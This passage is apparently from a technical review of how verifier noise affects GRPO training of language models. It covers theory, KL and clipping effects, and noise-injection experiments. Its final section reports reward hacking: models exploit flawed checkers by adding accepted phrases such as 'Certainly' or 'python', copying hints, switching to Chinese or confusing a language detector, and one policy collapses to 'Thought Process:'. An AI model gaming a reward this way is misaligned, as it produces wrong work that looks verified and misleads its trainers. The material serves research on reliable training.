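The full version of their model divides both correct and incorrect responses into several distinct approaches and adds equations for the share of each. The factor J / √(v(1 − v)) multiplies every one of these equations, so for a positive J the noise changes only the speed, and what Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate" is exact in this model. The policy passes through the same sequence of states as it would with a perfect verifier, and in both cases the correct approach that was most common at the start crowds out the others.

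The change in speed is not a constant, however. Let e = 1 − s be the remaining error. Near perfect accuracy, v approaches 1 − FNR. If the FNR is above zero, the standard deviation settles at √(FNR(1 − FNR)), and the solution is approximately

e = √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (ηJt)

after t steps. If the FNR is zero, the standard deviation shrinks along with the error, which keeps the updates larger, and the solution is approximately

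e = 4 / (η²Jt²)

Doubling the length of a run therefore cuts the error to a quarter if the verifier is perfect or makes only false positives, but only to half if it makes any false negatives. The next table, computed by solving the equation numerically, shows the number of steps with each of the same three verifiers as a multiple of the number with a perfect verifier.

| Verifier | From 1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% | From 50% to 99.9% |
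|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.2, FNR 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| FPR 0.3, FNR 0 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FPR 0, FNR 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 10.5 |

Plain policy gradient would need 1.43 times as many steps in every cell. The multiples for GRPO range from 1.2 to 10.5, so with large groups, J alone is a poor predictor of how long a GRPO run will take.

The January 2026 version of Rad and colleagues' paper has an inverted formula, which makes the ratio of the speed with noise to the speed without it proportional to 1/J. Dividing their noisy equation by their noise-free one instead gives the relative signal from above, J√(s(1 − s)) / √(v(1 − v)). The factor 1/J applies to the number of steps and is exact only at accuracies where the noisy and clean rewards have the same standard deviation.

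They make a similar slip with the late-stage rates, which they cite to support their experimental finding that false negatives did less damage than false positives at J = 0.3. But the decline is faster for the verifier without false negatives, so the rates imply that false negatives should do more damage. The gap at low accuracy is a better explanation, since their model started at about 13% accuracy and never came near the late stage.

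### Small groups

In practice, groups are small. Rad and colleagues sample 8 responses per prompt, and Plesner and colleagues sample 16. The mean and standard deviation therefore vary from group to group, and the algorithm normalizes each group's rewards separately. Because normalization is nonlinear, the average advantage differs from the result of normalizing the average rewards.

For independent errors, the direction survives anyway. Once the verdict on a response is known, its advantage depends only on the verdicts on the other responses, and these do not depend on whether this response was correct. A correct response is more likely to be accepted than an incorrect one by exactly J. So for a group of any size,

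gap = J × (expected advantage if accepted − expected advantage if rejected)

An accepted response never has a negative advantage and a rejected one never has a positive advantage, so the bracket cannot be negative. It is positive whenever both acceptance and rejection are possible, and the gap then has the same sign as J.

The size of the gap does change. A single accepted response among G has an advantage of √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight, and no response can have more. This limits how much clean training can gain from rare successes. At 5% accuracy the clean gap is 4.59 in a very large group but 2.47 in groups of eight, where two thirds of groups contain no correct response and leave the model unchanged. Noise then has less to take away. For the verifier with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, the relative signal is

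| Group size | 5% accuracy | 50% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

In groups of eight, the ratio of noisy to clean progress per step stays between about 0.56 and 0.70 at every accuracy, so training needs roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times as many steps. The sevenfold slowdown on the way to 99.9% accuracy occurs with very large groups. With eight responses, the clean gap stops growing once failures are rare, and the error then falls as 1/t even with a perfect verifier. The simple rule that noise stretches training by about 1/J is therefore more accurate for small groups than the large-group equation suggests. The updates are still just as random, which requires extra samples when correct answers are rare.

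### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner and colleagues study noise that affects all the responses in a group together. In their main experiments, a single random decision per group either reverses every test result, with probability p, or leaves them all unchanged. Each response still has an error rate of p whether or not it is correct, so J = 1 − 2p and the expected reward is the same as for independent flips.

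Since a reversal only changes the signs of the advantages, a response with a clean advantage of A has an average advantage of

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

This is exactly J times the clean advantage, for any group size and any mix of correct and incorrect responses.

Independent flips and whole-group flips give different average advantages. In a group of eight responses with one correct and p = 0.1, the clean advantages are 2.65 for the correct response and −0.38 for the others, a gap of 3.02. Whole-group flips reduce the average gap to 2.42, and independent flips reduce it to 2.13. In both cases, the expected reward is 0.9 for a correct response and 0.1 for an incorrect one. The same expected rewards can therefore produce different expected advantages, so the two error rates do not fully determine how fast GRPO learns.

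Plesner and colleagues also ran a version with unequal rates, in which all the correct responses in a group may be rejected and, independently, all the incorrect ones may be accepted. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, 72% of groups keep their clean advantages. In 2% of groups both errors occur and every advantage changes sign. In the remaining 26% only one error occurs, so all responses get the same reward and the group has no effect. The average is again 0.7 times the clean advantage.

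Swapping the two rates leaves these percentages unchanged. Plesner and colleagues point out that this design therefore cannot show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Their identities also hold only if the noise applies to every response in the group. If some responses receive a fixed format penalty that the noise does not affect, a reversal no longer just changes the signs.

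### Clipping and the optimizer

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Plesner and colleagues clip ρ at 0.8 and 1.28. If the advantage is positive, raising ρ above 1.28 no longer increases the objective, and if the advantage is negative, lowering ρ below 0.8 no longer increases it.

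The clipped objective is not proportional to the advantage. Suppose a token has a clean advantage of 1 and its ratio ρ has reached 1.5. With clean rewards the objective is flat there, so it doesn't push the token's probability any higher. If a flip changes the advantage to −1, the objective becomes −ρ, which has a slope of −1 and pushes the ratio down. With a 10% chance of a flip, the average objective therefore has a slope of −0.1 instead of zero.

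Plesner and colleagues give the general formula for whole-group flips:

expected clipped objective = (1 − 2p) × clean clipped objective − p × |A| × distance of ρ outside the clipping range

Inside the clipping range, the last term is zero and the gradient is J times the clean gradient. Outside it, the last term pulls the ratio back, so noise makes clipping limit large changes more strongly. At the first update from a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Rad and colleagues show more generally that for a small enough learning rate, clipping does not change the mean-field equation to leading order.

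Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a small bias. That bias can still accumulate over a long training run, but when J is clearly positive, it competes with a real signal.

The optimizer also complicates the scaling. Most language-model training, including that of Plesner and colleagues, uses Adam, which divides each parameter's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Multiplying every gradient by 0.7 would therefore leave the updates almost unchanged. Adam slows down when the average gradient shrinks relative to its randomness. For the one-parameter policy with 30% accuracy, the running example's noise lowers the ratio of the average gradient to its standard deviation to 64% of its clean value. If randomness dominates the gradient, Adam's average step also shrinks to about 64% of its clean size. If the batch is large enough to average out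 most of the randomness, the step barely shrinks.

### The KL penalty

Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the KL divergence is the policy's average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

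At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. This requires the expected reward of y minus β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) to be the same for all responses, so the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(expected reward of y / β)

With a perfect verifier, this multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β) relative to the incorrect ones. With class-conditional noise, the expected rewards are FPR + J and FPR. The FPR cancels, which leaves

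odds of a correct answer = reference odds × exp(J/β)

Suppose that the reference policy is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and that 1/β is 3. With a perfect verifier, the optimal policy's odds are 0.25 × 20.1 = 5.0, an accuracy of 83%. Its accuracy falls to 67% at J = 0.7 and 53% at J = 0.5. At J = 0 the optimal policy is the reference policy, because no gain in reward outweighs the penalty for moving away from it. At J = −0.5 accuracy is still 5%, because the penalty limits the damage from a misleading verifier.

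This is an exception to the invariance result. Noise multiplies the differences in reward by J but leaves the penalty at full strength, so the optimum is less accurate. Multiplying β by J makes the objective equal to J times the clean objective plus a constant, which returns the optimum to 83%. Dividing the rewards by J has the same effect. Both require an estimate of J, which the trainer may not have.

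### Why the two theories disagree

El Mansouri and colleagues appear to contradict Rad and colleagues. They prove that noise leads GRPO to a strictly worse final accuracy, however long training lasts. Their analysis combines group normalization with a fixed KL penalty. At each iteration the policy moves to the exact optimum of the penalized objective, using advantages normalized at the previous policy's acceptance rate v. The new odds are

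reference odds × exp( J / (β√(v(1 − v))) )

The clean version of this step has 1 / √(s(1 − s)) in place of J / √(v(1 − v)). Since the relative signal is below 1, the noisy step always leads to a lower accuracy than the clean step from the same starting point. Repeating either step can bring accuracy to a fixed point, where it no longer changes. The lowest noisy fixed point is therefore below the lowest clean one and, if there are several, the highest noisy one is below the highest clean one. If J is positive, the noisy policy is still more accurate than the reference policy at every iteration.

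The table shows where training settles for the running example's verifier when it starts from the reference policy and 1/β is 1.

| Reference accuracy | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier, same β | Noisy verifier, 0.7 × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 51% | 68% |
| 5% | 31% | 19% | 29% |

Multiplying β by J recovers most of the loss but is no longer exact, because normalization also changes the scale of the rewards. The exact factor is the relative signal at the clean fixed point, which is 0.70 in the first row and 0.66 in the second.

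The two papers differ mainly in whether they include the penalty. The mean-field equation behind "rate, not fate" has no KL term, and Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments. When they add a penalty to the equation, they too find that training settles at an accuracy below 100% that depends on J. Their formula for that accuracy differs from the one above, partly because they derive the drift from the reward and the drift from the penalty in different ways. But both formulas give an accuracy above the reference accuracy when J is positive and below it when J is negative. In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Rad and colleagues write that noise "primarily" rescales convergence time, which does not rule out such effects.

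The disagreement also shrinks as the penalty weakens. Without normalization, a reference accuracy of 20% and 1/β = 10 give a best accuracy of 99.98% with a perfect verifier and 97.4% at J = 0.5. As β approaches zero, both approach 100%. Noise should therefore mainly slow training when there is no KL penalty, and also lower the best accuracy when the penalty is strong.

The two cases can look alike in practice because training runs stop after a fixed number of steps. A run that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy, even if it would eventually have caught up. Lower final accuracy under noise is therefore compatible with both theories unless the experiment also varies β or continues until accuracy levels off.

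## What have training experiments with injected noise found?

To test the theory, experimenters take a task with an accurate checker, reverse some of its verdicts at random during training, and grade the trained model with the true verdicts. The sign of J predicts the direction of learning well. Models generally improve when J is clearly positive, and one model lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. But models trained with noise usually score lower than those trained without it. When J is at least 0.3, the gap ranges from less than 1 to 27 percentage points.

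### From J = 1 to J = −0.1

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit-test results as the truth and randomly flipped the verdict on each response at chosen error rates. All runs used GRPO with groups of eight, clipping at 0.2 and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 steps, about two passes through the problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems. The table shows accuracy after training, averaged over five runs per setting. The last column gives the average signal as a fraction of the noise-free signal, calculated with the previous section's formula for small groups at 13% accuracy.

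| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy | Change (points) | Share of clean gain | Predicted signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 | – | −0.08 |

For positive J, the share of the clean run's gain that noisy runs achieve roughly follows the predicted signal. Noise that only slowed training would produce this pattern. However, accuracy was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment cannot show that noisy and clean runs end at the same accuracy. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would level off.

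At J = 0.3, the model trained with only false negatives was about 1.4 points more accurate than the one trained with only false positives, a difference of about eight problems out of 594. The late-stage rates that Rad and colleagues cite suggest the opposite order, as explained in the previous section. The difference in predicted signal, 0.33 against 0.27, is in the right direction but explains only part of the difference in gains. The extra randomness that false positives add when few answers are right may explain some of the rest.

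At J = −0.1, the model went from solving one problem in eight to solving about one in 600. The misleading signal was a twelfth as strong as the clean one, yet it lowered accuracy more than clean training raised it. Rad and colleagues suggest that the limit on response length was part of the cause. As the model got worse, it may have written more responses that exceeded the limit. The training software gives these a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

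### Flipping whole groups

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, using 374 for training and 90 for validation. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed. Their main experiment used the whole-group flips described in the previous section, with 16 responses per group and no KL penalty. The untrained model's average reward was 0.487. The next table shows the average reward at two fixed points late in training, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference from clean training.

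| Flip rate p | J | Runs | Late reward | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The model kept 95% of the clean gain at J = 0.4 and 79% at J = 0.2. The September 2026 version of the paper, which narrows earlier claims, says that these averages do not establish a general tolerance threshold. The intervals include losses of several points, and they reflect only variation between runs on the same 90 problems. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, because the noise did not affect the format penalty.

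Plesner and colleagues' results differ greatly from those of Rad and colleagues, although the two teams sampled a similar number of responses in total, about 200,000 and 180,000 respectively. Plesner and colleagues used far fewer problems. Their 260 rounds of 48 problems amount to about 33 passes through the training set and some 530 responses per problem, while the runs of Rad and colleagues had fewer than 20 responses per problem. Because the noise is redrawn on each of the 33 passes, an occasional reversal matters little, and the model has time to approach its ceiling.

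At p = 50%, the four runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34 in late reward. Their best scores averaged 0.599, above the untrained model's score, but their late scores averaged well below it. This fits the prediction that a run at J = 0 drifts, with the formatting penalty as its only reliable training signal.

The choice of measure also affects how harmful noise appears. At p = 40%, the probability that a single program passed all three tests fell from 81.4% to 75.6%, based on the best checkpoints of two runs per setting. The probability that at least one of 16 programs passed was 89.4% with and without noise. The model trained with noise was less reliable on a single attempt, but it could still solve about as many problems in 16 attempts.

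Plesner and colleagues also compared four noise structures at a flip rate of 10%. They flipped test results for a whole group at once, for one test across all responses in the group, for all tests of one response, or for each test of each response separately. All four give a response with true reward r the same expected reward, 0.1 + 0.8r, so the ranking of policies by expected reward does not change. The table shows the reward at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets.

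| What each random decision reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All results in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for every response | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test for one response | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Noise shared across a group did less harm than noise drawn separately for each response. This matches the previous section's example, in which whole-group flips weakened the average advantages less than independent flips did. Most conditions had only one or two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

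A further sweep covered 25 combinations of FPR and FNR from 5% to 50%, with the errors again shared by each group. As the previous section explained, exchanging the two rates makes no real difference in this design. Among the ten pairs of runs with exchanged rates, the run with more false negatives had the higher best score in six, the run with more false positives did in three, and one pair tied. These differences must be chance, so the largest, 2.6 points, indicates roughly how far two single runs can differ under equivalent noise.

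The whole-group result may extend beyond programming. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after clean training and 60.3% after training with a 30% flip rate. Each training setting had one run, and the score is the best from that run.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also reversed verdicts question by question, at rates up to 50%. According to Egashira and colleagues' summary, Lv and Xie's team concluded that performance drops little with up to 40% of labels flipped, where J is 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

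The theorem does not explain a collapse at that level, but the model may be hard to train. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, the same model's reward peaked at 0.658 with clean verdicts and fell to 0.505 by the end. With 10% noise, it peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542. Noise may have sped up an instability that was already there.

### Does more compute close the gap?

If noise only slows learning, extra computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They flipped verdicts independently, with FPR and FNR each ranging from 0 to 50%, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per question, for a total of 108 settings per model. They ran each setting once, for a single pass through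 the data, with a KL weight of 0.01 and clipping at 0.2.

They conclude that the gap persists. In the equation they fit to the larger model's final accuracies, doubling the number of responses adds 3.4 points, while 40% symmetric noise subtracts about 18. Going from 8 to 32 responses therefore adds 6.8 points, which is less than half of the loss.

Results were more favourable in another experiment, which used symmetric noise and 4 to 64 responses per question. The larger model did better with 30% noise and 64 responses than with a perfect verifier and 4 responses. For the smaller model, 64 responses made up for 40% noise in the same comparison. More computation can make up for noise, but a noise-free run with the same computation usually does better.

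This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it first appears. The prediction of Rad and colleagues concerns the number of updates, and sampling more responses makes each update less random without adding any. Mitsuhashi and colleagues observe that heavily noisy runs take many more steps to reach their final level, but they did not vary the length of training. They chose a single pass because the training reward had levelled off by then in preliminary runs. If that was the noisy reward, it would be a poor guide, because at J = 0.2 a 5-point rise in accuracy raises the reward by only 1 point.

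Their fitted equation also predicts, oddly, that the larger model does best with an FPR of about 30% and no false negatives, scoring about 8 points higher than with a perfect verifier. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that false positives may regularize training, preventing the model from fitting its training data too closely, and they cite Plesner and colleagues in support. But Plesner and colleagues say in the revised version of their paper that this effect remains untested. A simpler explanation is that the equation is quadratic. If accuracy is nearly flat under light noise and then falls steeply, a quadratic curve can fit the steep part only by bulging upwards in the flat part.

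The same equation supports the theory, although its authors do not mention this. For the larger model, predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on J. Two verifiers with the same J differ in predicted accuracy by at most a little over two points, regardless of how their errors divide between the two types.

### Ten passes with independent flips

El Mansouri and colleagues trained for longer, with ten passes through GSM8K, and still found substantial losses in accuracy. They used a KL weight of 0.01, groups of five, no clipping and one fixed seed. Most of their runs used the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy without correction for the noise.

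| FPR | FNR | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily as J falls for both models. With standard GRPO and the running example's error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell 2.7 points, from 78.4% to 75.7%. Rad and colleagues measured a similar loss of 2.2 points at the same rates on a different task.

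Results on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, were much less regular. At J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.9% to 34.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B barely changed, from 52.8% to 52.6%. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse at J = 0.7 than at J = 0.3.

El Mansouri and colleagues interpret their results as support for their theorem that noise lowers the final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty. The theorem is sound, but the effect should be tiny at a penalty weight of 0.01. Even at J = 0.1, the previous section's formula for the best policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. That would raise a reference accuracy of 5% to 99.9%, but the measured accuracy was at most 48.4%. The formula assumes that the model can adjust the probability of each response separately. A real network may have to move further from the reference to gain the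 same accuracy, but the penalty probably still explains little of the lost accuracy.

They also tested clipping, in runs of only 50 steps with Llama-3.2-1B. Without correction, accuracy was

| Clipping range around 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| −0.2 to +0.2 | 57.0% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| −0.2 to +0.28 | 57.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| −0.1 to +0.15 | 50.3% | 43.6% | 34.4% |

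The two common clipping settings raised accuracy by about 6 points at every noise level, but accuracy still dropped by 8 to 10 points from J = 0.7 to J = 0.3, about the same as without clipping. The tightest setting made training more sensitive to noise.

### Fresh problems at every step

Egashira and colleagues avoided repeated problems by generating new decimal sums throughout training. They ran 500 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four responses per problem. They studied mainly systematic errors, which the next section covers, but included random flips of one type at a time. These are the accuracies on 500 new problems:

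| Verifier | J | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 1 | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20% false negatives | 0.8 | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| 20% false positives | 0.8 | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| 50% false negatives | 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| 50% false positives | 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |

They say moderate random noise causes a delay but does not significantly change final performance. That fits Qwen3-1.7B, which lost at most 3.4 points, but it understates the loss for OLMo3-7B, which, with 50% false negatives, ended 13.5 points below the clean run.

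One possible explanation is the learning rate, which followed a cosine schedule and so fell gradually over the run. A delayed model therefore has most of its learning left to do when its updates are becoming small. A curve that flattens at the end of such a run does not show that the model has reached its limit. When the team repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for only 250 steps, the delayed runs ended further behind the clean one, which the team attributes to the shorter training.

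### False positives or false negatives?

Experimenters disagree about which type of error does more harm. Rad and colleagues warn particularly against false positives, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues recommend reducing false negatives. These views may be compatible because, as discussed in the previous section, at equal J false positives weaken GRPO's average signal more below 50% accuracy, and false negatives weaken it more above 50%.

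| Model | Accuracy after clean training | More harmful error at equal J | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 21% | False positives | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K (fitted) | 46% | False positives | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K (fitted) | 65% | False negatives | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 86% | False positives | 1.9 |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 94% | False negatives | 7.4 |

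The first row is at J = 0.3 and the others are at J = 0.5. The two fitted rows use the equations of Mitsuhashi and colleagues with 16 responses per question. They conclude that false negatives are generally worse, but their equation for the smaller model gives the opposite result.

Four of the five comparisons are in the direction the theory predicts, and Qwen3-1.7B is the exception. This evidence is only suggestive, because models pass through a range of accuracies during training and several of the differences are no larger than the 2.6 points that separated equivalent runs in the sweep by Plesner and colleagues.

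### Why do the losses differ so much?

The next table compares one setting from each experiment. J is between 0.3 and 0.5 in every row, and all the noise is random.

| Experiment | Noise drawn for | Passes through data | KL weight | Clipping | Runs | J | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | each response | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 to 16.0 |
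| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | each group | 33 | 0 | 0.2 / 0.28 | 4 | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B (fitted) | each response | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B | each response | 10 | 0.01 | none | 1 | 0.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | each response | 1 (500 steps) | not given | not given | 1 | 0.5 | 93.5 | 80.0 to 87.4 |

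Training length is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the first two rows. The shorter experiment stopped while accuracy was still rising, and the longer one came close to its maximum accuracy. The longer one still does not prove that noisy and clean runs reach the same final accuracy, because some of its runs were still improving at the last common evaluation.

Noise structure explains a smaller part of the difference. Plesner and colleagues kept the model, task and budget the same and found that drawing noise separately for each response, instead of once for each group, lowered Qwen3 8B's score by another 2 to 3 points at a flip rate of 10%. Results for whole-group flips, including those of Lv and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to how much independent noise training can tolerate.

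The KL penalty and clipping explain less of the effect of noise than the theoretical dispute might suggest. A KL weight of 0.01 is too small to matter much in the formula, and OLMo3-7B lost more than 13 points in an experiment whose listed settings include no KL penalty. Clipping raised accuracy at every noise level tested, but extra noise reduced accuracy by about the same amount with or without it.

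None of these factors explains why models differ within one experiment. On MATH at J = 0.3, with the same algorithm and error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. Chance variation between single runs could account for a few points of this difference, but hardly all of it. J and the training settings do not yet predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

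## What if errors depend on more than correctness?

The guarantee no longer holds if a verifier's errors also depend on the wording, format or length of a response. The policy with the highest expected reward may then never answer correctly, even when the FPR and FNR are both low. In experiments, some systematic errors only slowed training or inflated the reward, while others destroyed nearly all of a model's ability. The outcome depends largely on whether the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

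### Where the proof breaks

In the proof, all correct responses shared one acceptance probability and all incorrect ones another, so both could move outside the average. Now let a(y) be the probability that the verifier accepts response y to some prompt. If a(y) differs between two correct responses, or between two incorrect ones, it must stay inside:

expected verifier reward = average over the policy's responses of a(y)

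An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best-rewarded policy always gives the response with the highest a(y). This response is certain to be correct only if

highest a(y) among correct responses > highest a(y) among incorrect responses

This condition reduces to J > 0 under class-conditional noise. In general, it can fail at any value of J below 1, because J depends on average acceptance rates, while the condition depends on the highest ones, even if very few responses reach them.

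Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers. It also accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, which 2% of wrong answers do, and rejects all other wrong answers. Its FPR is 0.02, its FNR is 0.1 and its J is 0.88, well above the 0.7 of the running example. A policy that is always right gets an average reward of 0.9, but a policy that is always wrong and always includes the phrase gets 1. If the verifier instead accepted a random 2% of wrong answers, a policy that is always wrong would get only 0.02.

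This example assumes that the phrase does not raise the reward for correct answers. If the phrase made the verifier accept any response, correct and incorrect answers containing it would both earn 1, and the two policies would tie.

Even when the condition holds, it preserves only the best policy, not the ranking of the others. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, 90% of near misses and no other wrong answers. A policy that is always right still earns the most reward. But a policy that always narrowly misses averages 0.9, while one that is right 80% of the time and far off otherwise averages 0.8. A model that cannot reach full accuracy may therefore earn more reward by always narrowly missing.

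### Why the error rates drift

The FPR and FNR are averages over the responses a policy writes. In the phrase example, the FPR is the share of wrong answers that contain the phrase. It starts at 2% and changes as the model's writing changes, even though the verifier stays the same.

A simple model of training shows how far the policy can move. Suppose it starts at 30% accuracy. Each round multiplies the probability of each kind of response by e raised to its acceptance probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This gives the optimum of a KL-penalized step with β = 1, where the penalty is measured against the previous round's policy.

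| Round | Correct | Wrong, with phrase | Wrong, without phrase | FPR | J | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.4% | 68.6% | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 90.7% | 7.0% | 2.3% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.03% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 12.6% | 87.4% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.99 |

Accuracy peaks at 91% after about six rounds, when the FPR reaches 0.9 and J reaches zero. In this model, the sign of J under the current policy determines whether accuracy rises or falls next. The initial J of 0.88 therefore correctly predicts the early progress but not the eventual collapse. Expected reward rises throughout, so a trainer who watched only the reward would miss the collapse.

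Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same effect for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let p be the overall acceptance rate and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), and

rate of change of accuracy = (1 − q) × rate of change of p − p × rate of change of q

When training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, p never falls. Accuracy still falls whenever the second term exceeds the first, that is, when accepted responses shift towards wrong ones faster than total acceptance grows. In one of their simulations, accuracy rose steadily when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

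They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right final pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Accuracy was this low even though correct answers earned the same reward as copying the hint. Moya and colleagues deliberately made the shortcut easy and had first fine-tuned the model on examples that included it, so the result shows how bad the outcome can be but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

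Verifiers can fail in the same way without being deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model judge that tended to accept stock phrases that open a reasoning process. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In another set of runs, 5 of 10 collapsed on mathematics problems, and most of the false positives were empty answers.

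### Patterns that delay, stall or destroy learning

Egashira and colleagues built systematic errors into an exact checker for decimal sums and kept the training set-up from their experiments with random flips. A program could still grade every response correctly, so they could track true accuracy and both error rates during training. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Systematic error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
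|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a bracket notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that do not use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers that are off by less than 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

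The false negatives mostly delayed the model's improvement. It first learned to avoid the notation the verifier rejected, and then the rewards were accurate again. In one case, however, OLMo3-7B was still nine points behind the clean run after 500 steps.

A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Its FNR was close to 1 at the start, but Qwen learned to get around it by answering in Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Such workarounds are possible only if the model can produce correct answers that the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejects every answer to a category of questions, changing the style doesn't help, and the model learns nothing from training on that category.

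The false positives did more harm. When the checker accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then received the same reward, so learning stalled. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect: the model added it to otherwise ordinary solutions, and the checker soon stopped distinguishing correct ones from incorrect ones.

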